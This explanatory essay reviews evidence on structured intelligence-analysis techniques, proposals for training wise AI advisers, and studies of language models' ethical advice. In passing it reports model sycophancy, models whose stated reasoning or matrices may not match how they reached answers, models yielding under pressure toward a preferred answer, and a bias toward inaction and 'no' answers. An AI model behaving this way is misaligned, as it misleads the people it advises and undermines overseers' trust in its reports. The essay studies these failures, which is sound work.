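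The course had some benefits. Fifteen ACH analysts checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, but only one untrained analyst did. ACH analysts were also much better at recognising which features were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for untrained analysts. But among ACH analysts, this skill was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their probabilities, possibly because the counting rule discards most of what they noticed.

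The training didn't make analysts more consistent. Nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed a comparison reached conclusions that followed from their work.

Overall, the six or so worthwhile tests of ACH have found little or no benefit to judgment. In one, 191 law students assessed a suspect's guilt, and those trained in ACH did no better at avoiding confirmation bias than those who had only read about it. Analysts may also be less prone to confirmation bias than Heuer thought. When 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets worked through some short puzzles, only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence, while 66% weighed the evidence on both sides. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with only a third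 of those who relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends.

### What worked better

The fifty analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average gap between their probabilities and the correct ones was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking numbers at random would have given a gap of 33 points.

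A simple statistical correction helped far more than the training. The researchers replaced each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the fifty analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging their corrected answers cut it to 9 points, and averaging in groups of three gave much of the improvement.

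The correction is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew nothing and said 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 13.5 points. The correction mostly removed exaggeration. Averaging helped more because it also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do. The same benefit would be easy to get with AI advisers, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

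Some other structured techniques have better support than ACH. Experiments show that brainstorming can produce more ideas, but five people who work alone and then pool their lists come up with more distinct ideas than five people in the usual face-to-face meeting. Experiments also suggest that a devil's advocate can improve a group's decisions. But Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which one did not make people genuinely rethink the view they already preferred, and sometimes made them more confident in it.

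### How defenders reply

Heuer and Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to succeed. Face validity is a reasonable argument for trying a technique but a weak one for requiring it. ACH had face validity, but it appeared to succeed for years partly because hardly anyone tested it.

A better reply is that real intelligence problems don't come with four hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help with a neat problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That seems right for weighing evidence, but not for coming up with hypotheses. Their puzzle gave everyone the four possible tribes, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed.

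Defenders can also point out that only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it after a short course, not as Heuer designed it. But an agency that adopts ACH gets the version its analysts use, and Heuer's version would have ended in a tie on this puzzle.

More fundamentally, accuracy isn't the only purpose of structured techniques. Artner and colleagues looked at 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found explicit use of these techniques in 18. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. A minister might well benefit from the wider range even if the main forecast were no better. The study was a small pilot that didn't measure accuracy, and its reviewers could see which papers used the techniques. Analysts may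 also choose scenarios for subjects where many outcomes already seem possible, which could partly explain the wider range.

Artner and colleagues found that none of the agencies they contacted routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. By then, adoption had made good tests harder to run. In some earlier experiments, members of the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it. Dhami and colleagues could recruit no more than fifty analysts because the organisation changed its training. Agencies should probably test whether a procedure works before teaching it to everyone.

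### Language models with the same techniques

Language models could remove one obstacle to using structured techniques, the amount of time they take. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, is running a programme to try to build something quicker. SC Media's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA* quotes the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, as saying that analysts are often too busy to use a structured technique.

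Rieber's programme is called REASON. Analysts would write a draft, and the software would point out evidence they had missed, including contrary evidence, and strengths and weaknesses in their reasoning. It would not write the report for them. The programme's description, IARPA's *REASON*, compares the software to an automatic grammar checker.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the Iraqi weapons case as a reason to improve intelligence analysis. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence. A tool that flagged how heavily their analysis relied on one source could have been very useful if someone had acted on the flag.

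IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on REASON and to have a separate team test whether the software leads to better reports. That is a better order of events than ACH's. IARPA does not appear to have published results yet, so it is too early to say whether REASON works.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of language models using these techniques. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, such as accident reports and research papers, and asked 15 language models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once by choosing from 12 structured techniques, including ACH and brainstorming. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the wins and losses gave each model a rating, much as in chess.

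The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, almost 60 points, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. The average change across all 15 models was almost zero.

But the effect depended heavily on the subject. In accident investigations, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, while in biomedical research 13 of the 15 did worse. One possible reason is that the accident cases allowed several hypotheses and the biomedical ones asked for only one. Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models used the techniques to produce plenty of good ideas but left many out of the final answer. If that is the main problem, it may be easy to fix, for example by having the model justify each idea it drops.

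Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the automatic judge, so the judge's ratings probably reflect real differences between the models. The ratings measure whether the hypotheses were well supported, varied and useful, but not whether they were true. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

Other recent work also leaves accuracy an open question. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and then checks both against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with worked scenarios and experts' opinions, roughly the kind of evidence that once made ACH look convincing.

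*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 language models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it under pressure towards a particular answer. A procedure that made an AI adviser record its ratings of the evidence before learning which answer the minister wanted might help it resist such pressure. The study did not test this, and the history of ACH is a good reason not to assume it would work.

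### What an AI adviser could borrow

Testing a procedure should be much easier with AI than it was with analysts. Dhami and colleagues needed an agency's cooperation to recruit fifty people for half a day. A developer can run an AI adviser on thousands of past cases, with and without a procedure, and no adviser in the comparison group will have learned the procedure from a colleague. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest testing each model and each kind of problem separately, since a procedure that helps one model investigate an accident may make another worse at biology.

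An AI adviser could also keep the matrix but combine the evidence with Bayes' rule, as Kvarberg's networks do, instead of counting inconsistencies. The matrix's layout is worth testing too. In an experiment with 161 people, mostly students, at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses as rows instead of columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence.

The written record seems worth keeping even if it never makes the advice more accurate. If the soldiers close the border, officials can look up whether the adviser underestimated the chance of a closure, misread the roadblocks or never listed a closure. They can then correct that specific mistake, which is hard to do with only a confident paragraph. An ecologist or a diplomat can also object to a single rating before the minister decides.

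This only works if the record shows how the adviser reached its conclusion. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts filled in a matrix and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it, and an AI system could produce a matrix to justify an answer it had reached some other way. Software can easily check that a conclusion matches the ratings. A harder test would be to change one important rating, have the adviser continue from there, and see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

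## How could an AI system be trained to give wise advice?

Requiring an AI adviser to fill in a matrix doesn't make it better at judging what belongs in each cell. It learns that mostly in training, when developers adjust the model to do better on some measure, such as matching a known answer or earning a high rating from a person. Chess and arithmetic have reliable measures, but nobody has one for wise advice, and the proposals differ mainly in what they use instead.

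### Leong's four approaches

The broadest comparison is by Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, who describes the assessments in it as "hot-takes". Leong considers four approaches:

| Approach | Training signal | Possible signal for the gene drive adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What people judged wise have said | A respected health adviser's past answers to ministers |
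| Direct | Many people's demonstrations and ratings | Officials' scores for draft briefs |
| Principled | A theory of what wisdom is | Scores for whether a brief follows the theory |
| Scattergun | Users' ratings of maxims from a fixed list | Ministers' votes on "look before you leap" |

Leong favours training models to imitate wise people. Developers would start with a model trained on internet text, train it further on better and better writing, and then make a separate copy for each wise person. Trainers would judge whether the person would give a particular answer rather than whether the answer is wise. This is much easier to check, because they can ask the person or, if the person is dead, test the model against writing held back from training. It may also be safer, because if the model fools its trainers, they form a false belief about what somebody thinks, which usually does less harm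 than a false belief about what to do.

Living people can also answer the questions where the model's predictions are least certain, and reconsider views that seem contradictory. Each copy would keep one person's outlook intact, which matters because good principles can conflict. For example, Leong says Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish.

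The main difficulty is getting enough good data from the right people, who may not agree to take part. The test also measures only how closely the system resembles the adviser, so a perfect copy of an adviser who is wrong about gene drives will be wrong about them too. Choosing whom to copy is subjective, but Leong replies that the direct approach involves the same choice and makes it harder to see, because the raters are anonymous. That seems right, and a minister who sees several named advisers disagree may be less inclined to trust any of them blindly. Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, valued the comparison of approaches more than the case for imitation, which did not convince her.

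The direct approach has the advantage that developers already know how to do it. They show a model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. The trouble is that raters can't easily tell which advice is wise. Suppose an answer's rating $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an unrelated amount $e$ for how appealing it sounds. If both vary around an average of zero in the usual bell-curve pattern, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, then

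$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If appeal varies three times as much as quality, only a tenth of a high rating reflects quality. Choosing the best-rated of 1,000 answers would gain about ten points on average, one for quality and nine for appeal, so the approach can still improve advice. But it could make advice worse if what makes answers appealing also lowers their quality, for instance if officials give higher scores to briefs that leave out objections to their plans.

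Leong thinks sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is especially likely here because the wording of a question about wisdom tends to reveal what the user already believes. Averaging many raters' judgments may also produce an inconsistent outlook. For Leong, the best version of the direct approach would be to combine several partial fixes, such as a second model that looks for flattery, "and hope for the best".

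Training an AI on a full theory of wisdom would produce the most coherent advice, but Leong doubts that researchers could finish such a theory even in fifty years. They would probably have to work through several frameworks, each exposing large blind spots in the one before. People would also still have to rate whether the model was following the theory, so much of the problem with ratings would remain.

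The scattergun approach is weak but relatively safe, because a model that can only choose from a fixed list can't write a manipulative argument. The model can still mislead by always choosing "he who hesitates is lost" for a minister who is eager to release the mosquitoes. The approach also gives little help with applying the maxims, so Leong would let a deliberately limited language model add notes on how each one fits the case.

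### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Johnson and colleagues point out that training usually rewards a model's outputs, not the reasoning behind them. A model can therefore learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to make them.

Suppose developers train an adviser on 100 past decisions about new technologies, and a cautious trial was the right choice in 90 of them. An adviser that always recommends a trial will get 90 right without considering the details of any of them. If the next 100 decisions are about fast-moving epidemics and a trial is right in only 20, it will get 80 wrong.

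Johnson and colleagues suggest first training the model to recognise which strategy a case calls for, such as intellectual humility, and then training it to carry out that strategy well. For the gene drive, the first step would teach the model to notice that it needs an ecologist, and the second would teach it to ask the ecologist a useful question. Alternatively, the model could state both its strategy and its answer, and earn a reward only if the combination is right.

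This should make it harder for the adviser to succeed by always recommending a trial, because it would also need to give the right reason each time. But the strategy a model states may not be the one it used, since models' accounts of their reasoning don't always match how they reached an answer. Someone also has to decide which strategy was right. Johnson and colleagues suggest using what a wise human would do, or whether people find the model's explanation acceptable. Both standards depend on the kind of human judgment that Leong worries about.

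They also consider the possibility that no amount of training would be enough, just as no amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk. Language models produce text a piece at a time, and later layers of the network don't feed back to earlier ones while a piece is being produced. But Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that models already do some planning, for instance to make a poem rhyme, and it is hard to see how AI could have found its recent mathematical proofs without more of it. Even so, some of their ideas for changing the design of AI systems seem worth trying:

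- **Checkpoints:** the system pauses when its confidence falls below a set level, then tries again or looks for outside confirmation.
- **Source ratings:** the system tracks how reliable each source has been. If a source was right 8 times out of 10 and then wrong 5 times in a row, its record falls from 80% to 53%, and the system gives it less weight.
- **Offline review:** between tasks, the system replays old problems, compares different lines of reasoning and updates its sense of how often it is right.

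Source ratings and offline review work best when the system eventually learns the right answer, which rarely happens with the hardest decisions. Checkpoints that make the system pause only when it is in doubt would miss confident mistakes. The doctors in Panama had no doubts about the bowls of water under the beds, so a system as confident as they were would not have paused to reconsider them.

### Training the component skills

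Gabriel Recchia would start with parts of wisdom that are easier to grade. *Should we just be building more datasets?* proposes collections of examples for skills such as finding errors, spotting arguments that mislead without saying anything false, and noticing a plan's harmful side effects. For example, a business plan might include a reasonable-sounding purchase of a rare mineral that would take nearly the whole world supply, which certain cancer treatments depend on. AI Impacts' summary of the proposal adds task decomposition, which means breaking a large problem into more manageable parts.

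Recchia also wants models to recognise that a long argument has gone wrong somewhere, even if they can't find the mistake. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. Developers could take arguments known to be correct, have a model insert subtle errors, and keep the versions that fool the model. They would then look for a check that shows something is wrong, such as putting the solution for $x$ back into the original equation. Finally, they would train the model on successful checks, including cases where the argument is sound and the model should raise no alarm.

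Recchia has since helped to build some of this with Mangat and other colleagues. *FindTheFlaws* presents their five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Experts either confirmed that a solution was right or marked its errors. The leading models tested varied in how well they found the errors, and on some tasks the experts beat even the best model.

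The main uncertainty is how far such skills carry over to other subjects. Recchia notes that a model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic but remain poor at finding them in philosophy or economics. Researchers could measure this fairly directly by training a model on some subjects and testing it on others, which makes this proposal easier to evaluate than most other proposals.

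Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, two of the competition's runners-up, focus on what they call cross-context deduction, which means combining premises learned in separate places. For example, a model might learn from one training document that people lose their immunity to malaria when the disease becomes rare, and from another that mosquitoes can evolve resistance to a gene drive. A good adviser would combine these facts and warn that the disease could return to a population with little immunity. According to AI Impacts, Popper and von Stengel argue that this skill is particularly useful in philosophy and probably harder for language models than related kinds of reasoning.

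David Manley, another judge, doubted that philosophy depends especially on deduction, since most philosophical arguments can also be written so that the premises only make the conclusion likely. He also thought the paper used "context" to mean roughly a field or source of information when discussing people, but the text in front of them when discussing models. The malaria example supports his first point, because the two facts make a deadly return more likely but don't prove it will happen. Combining scattered facts still seems important, whether or not the result is a deduction.

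Experiments on a much simpler version have had mixed results. Researchers teach a model that B is A's father and that C is B's teacher, then ask who taught A's father. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to answer such questions without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models did this reliably when the second step followed the pattern of their training, but always failed when it didn't. The network's lower layers correctly identified the father, but its upper layers had mainly learned to turn such intermediate results into answers rather than reason further about them. A new training method that lets the network reuse its reasoning circuitry substantially improved the results.

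A model can avoid much of this problem by writing out its reasoning, because after writing "A's father is B" it only has to recall B's teacher. But the question about A's father indicates which facts to look for, while a minister's question about mosquitoes includes no cue to consider human immunity.

### Can a reward represent what is right?

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks raises a more basic difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and the system learns to get as much reward as it can. Many researchers assume that, for any goal, some reward function can represent it. If so, some reward function should represent doing what is right, which is why Sparks considers the approach potentially promising.

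For Sparks, moral judgment means being able to step back from any goal and ask whether pursuing it would be good. A system with a fixed reward can't question that reward in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Sparks objects that people can want terrible things, and that after enough observation such a machine might become certain of its goal and stop questioning it.

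Permanent uncertainty might not help either. Suppose a machine always gives probability $p_i$ to each of several reward functions $r_i$. The standard way to act is then to maximise their average,

$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

which is just another fixed reward function. Sparks suspects that moral judgment may need a deeper kind of uncertainty that probabilities can't express, but doesn't know how a machine would act on it.

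Reinforcement learning also represents human actions poorly. A reinforcement learner usually treats a chess move as the same action regardless of who plays it or why, but for people the same move can be a blunder, a kindness to a child or part of a hustle.

Nguyen doubted the connection between uncertainty and moral reflection. Some researchers are more optimistic about rewards. Julia Haas, for example, argues in a 2020 paper that reinforcement learning is the best way to build morally aware AI. Sparks's objection also seems less serious for advisers than for systems that act on their own, because a minister can ask whether the recommended action is right. It still matters if the minister's goal is bad and the adviser can't question it.

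Sparks also criticises training a system to predict people's moral judgments, since this could freeze the views of imperfect people at one time and place. This is a good objection to copying historical figures, but Leong's living advisers could avoid some of the problem if they changed their minds, perhaps with the AI's help, and developers then updated the copies.

### How Anthropic trains for practical wisdom

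At least one major AI company, Anthropic, openly tries to train for practical wisdom. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its language model, Claude, to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out itself any rules the company might write. Lawfare compares this to Aristotle's practical wisdom. The comparison fits because Anthropic wants Claude to combine skilful judgment with real care for others, and Aristotle also thought practical wisdom required being good.

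Anthropic keeps some rules, which it thinks make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. An adviser built this way might use judgment when a minister asks about an island trial but follow a rule when someone asks for help making a biological weapon.

Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The company now believes a model needs to know the reasons for a principle to apply it well in new situations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data. The training signal therefore comes partly from the document and partly from Claude's reading of it, which could reduce the influence of raters who like flattery. But if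 Claude misunderstands a passage, the training data it writes may repeat the misunderstanding.

In a passage Zvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving the hard philosophical questions about ethics. This is a reasonable reply to Sparks for everyday advice. It is less reassuring for unprecedented decisions, where people's shared sense of what is reasonable may be a poor guide.

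The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, not how well the training works. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on a list of rules and the other on the same rules with the reasons for them, and then comparing their advice on problems that neither text covers.

### Is this just capability work?

Training that makes AI wiser may also make it better at everything else, including dangerous things. Cotton-Barratt replied that wisdom could still lag behind cleverness. The competition announcement suggested a useful way to compare methods, by measuring how much each one helps with wisdom relative to other kinds of reasoning.

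In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argues that AI companies should perhaps aim for a "wisdom explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. Wiser people are better at recognising good advice and questionable assumptions, so each gain in wisdom could make the next one easier. This could happen in a group of organisations where people and AI systems work together, as well as inside a single machine.

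Whether gains would keep building depends on how much each one adds to the next. If every gain leads to another that is $k$ times as large, with $k$ below 1, a first gain of $g$ eventually produces a total of

$$\frac{g}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.5$ the total is twice the first gain, and with $k = 0.9$ it is ten times. Leong only needs the process to reach a level somewhat above human wisdom, not to continue forever. But nobody knows what $k$ is for wisdom, or even how to measure the gains. A group that can't tell whether it is becoming wiser might just become more confident in its mistakes.

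Leong gives several reasons to think a wisdom explosion would be safer. It might work with relatively weak models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest, though Leong concedes that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did better when it spent longer thinking, made this less likely. Leong also argues that reckless groups would be less interested in wisdom and worse at starting the process, and that if they did succeed they might realise how foolish they had been. This seems too optimistic, because a ruthless company would still like an adviser that helps it avoid expensive mistakes.

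Nguyen thought that Popper and von Stengel's proposal could do more harm than good. She guessed that improving cross-context deduction would advance dangerous capabilities more than the help to philosophy could justify. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training text, but hints may remain scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, leading models showed some ability to infer hidden information from similarly scattered evidence in five tasks. Training that helped an adviser connect immunity with gene drives might also help a model reconstruct what its developers had removed.

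Recchia argues that if a little extra training is enough to bring out one of the skills in his datasets, the model already had it in some form, so much of the risk was already there. People could also use the improved model to check the work of more powerful systems. But he would worry if a dataset for recognising accumulated errors made models much better at planning in general, because it would then be adding a new ability. Developers could measure planning before and after the training, and keep the dataset out of their most powerful models if planning improved too much.

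## How good is the ethical advice of language models?

People have already begun to rely on AI for advice in their personal, social and professional lives, as Chen, Choi and colleagues note in *Growth First, Care Second* (2026). How good that advice looks depends heavily on what researchers measure. Readers rate it about as highly as a professional's, but models often give contradictory answers when someone rewords the question.

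### Readers like the advice

*ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test using 50 questions from ten advice columns. Each of 404 people saw one question with two answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Without knowing the sources, they rated GPT-4's explanations above those of university students.

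Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a much harder comparison than students. Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated his advice and the model's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they thought the model's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such findings with a grain of salt. One reason for caution is that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

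Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4 came out. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate, so that raters would compare the substance more than the style. The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and clergy. When raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, GPT-4 and Appiah scored about equally. When raters saw both answers without labels, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

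The experts chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 55.5% of the time, but there were only 11 of them. Their true rate of preference could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so we can't conclude that experts consider the model Appiah's equal. Only the general public showed a clear preference for GPT-4's advice, choosing it 59.6% of the time.

In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would accept such advice. People who had not seen any answers preferred AI advice to a human expert's for only 27% of dilemmas. Those who saw both answers with their sources chose the AI's 47% of the time, and those who saw them without sources chose it 54% of the time. The 27% is hard to compare with the other figures because the first group said whose advice they wanted, while the others said which answer was more useful. The 47% and 54% are easier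 to compare, and the difference suggests that labeling the advice as AI lowers how often people choose it by about seven percentage points.

On four fairly unemotional dilemmas, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear, people liked GPT-4 less after reading its advice. Appiah told the reader what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. This is some evidence that people notice when an adviser avoids the decision, at least when they want a plain answer.

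Good writing may account for much of the models' success. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style drove the high ratings in the original study. Meincke and colleagues accept that their experiments can't fully separate good advice from fluent writing. All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably get ratings at least as high.

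The ratings are decent evidence that readers find the advice clear and useful, which has some value for people who have nobody wise to ask. They are much weaker evidence that the advice is right. Raters saw only one AI answer to each dilemma, so they couldn't tell whether the model would recommend the opposite if the letter were phrased differently.

### The same dilemma, asked twice

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. It illustrates that language models tend to contradict themselves by answering "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on the call instead of helping.

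*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning that they preferred to do nothing even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias people didn't share. Both biases reappeared in a second set of rewritten dilemmas and in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

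The models' answers were also more altruistic than people's in the cooperation problems, such as one about saving water in a drought. Judged by those answers alone, the models might have seemed to give better moral advice than most people would.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of omission bias, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether the driver should stop him. A model that favors killing the deer should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If it answers no to both, it has recommended inaction each time, even though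 the friend would kill the deer only in the second version.

Across 13 models, the share of dilemmas with this pattern ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The share was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. In the three families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model did better. But a model with a low share can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended acting both times in 23% of dilemmas, which is as inconsistent as the first pattern.

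These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues chose hard cases. They had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the dilemmas where at least two consistently chose opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test showed the bias in 30% of the selected dilemmas, but in only about 17% of a random sample from the full set.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making those eight models think harder:

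| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The last two are standard advice for careful thinkers, but they made the models worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that models that give a cautious first answer then use their reasoning to defend it. As with the intelligence agencies' techniques, a procedure that sounds sensible can fail when tested. Even the principle-first method, which helped on average, made two of the eight models worse. The share of dilemmas in which Llama 3.1 8B recommended inaction twice rose from 49% to 90%.

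However, a model that simply favors the word "no" would appear to have omission bias on this test, because doing nothing is the "no" answer in both versions. At least some models do have this tendency. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

### Is the bias in the judgment or in the word "no"?

A model's "yes" to a moral question can reflect a real judgment, but it can also reflect a bias toward the word itself or toward whichever option is listed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these possibilities in newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, using about 1.35 million trials on ten models, with different amounts of reasoning.

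The basic method is to ask each question in two opposite forms. Let $p_+$ be how often the model supports an action when support means answering "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ how often it supports the action when support means answering "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's real view, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), and $b$ measures the effect of the wording. Suppose a model supports the gene drive 80% of the time in the first form and 40% in the second. Then $z$ is 0.2, a slight lean in favour, and $b$ is 0.4, a strong pull toward "yes". Varying the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B separates the other influences.

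Every configuration had some bias of this kind, but the biases differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall effect (−0.91). Most of it was a bias toward the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest came from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A developer who only compared opposite questions would have missed this model's largest bias.

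More reasoning often reduced these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall effect 0.70 closer to zero, and Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every type. But GPT-5.6-Luna still had a bias of 0.22 toward affirming the proposal at its highest reasoning setting.

Huang's results were more encouraging when the models could write their decisions in their own words. They committed to one course in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers. Two other models classified the decisions and never gave opposite verdicts when both considered an answer a clear commitment. The decisions also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a median correlation of 0.87. Most people who want advice write a paragraph and get several back, so the advice they get is probably more stable than the yes-or-no tests suggest. But consistency is only a minimum standard, because a model can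 give the same wrong answer every time.

Answers can also depend on who is involved. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex. They found significant biases, which a reader can't detect from a single answer about one person.

### Right answers and right reasons

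Suppose a model tells someone not to lend money to their brother. It may have based this on the brother's gambling, or it may discourage every loan. The answer is the same in both cases, but only advice based on the gambling would change for a brother who needs a deposit for a flat.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini with others at Google DeepMind and several universities, builds on this distinction. Haas and colleagues define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They think competence matters more for predicting what a model will do in new situations. They call for adversarial tests that try to expose a lack of competence and confirmatory tests that look for signs of it. They also want tests that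 allow for reasonable moral disagreement, since people all over the world use the same few models. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's contributors works, developers should settle whether a model is competent before anyone relies on it for decisions such as allocating organ transplants.

Existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. Matching those judgments doesn't show that a model's ethical advice is good. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to mathematics. Nobody would call a system good at mathematics because it perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems, since it would reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

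Some newer benchmarks, such as *MoReBench* (2025) and *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), try to grade the reasoning. *D2VBench* has 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer has three months to stop selling highly toxic products, but the dealer's father calls the change a betrayal of the family, and rival dealers threaten a boycott. The model is asked what it would do and why, and two other models match its answer to one or more of four prepared options. Each option has about 13 points that a good explanation might mention, such as the consequences, the risks and who is responsible. An answer that covers nine of 13 scores 69 out of 100, before the benchmark weights the options.

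GPT-5.1 scored highest of eight models in every category of values. But models get points for mentioning considerations, and a model can mention the poisoned river even if it didn't affect the model's choice. Longer answers would also tend to mention more considerations. The weights reflect what the designers think is right, so a low score could mean either that a model reasoned poorly or that its view differs from theirs.

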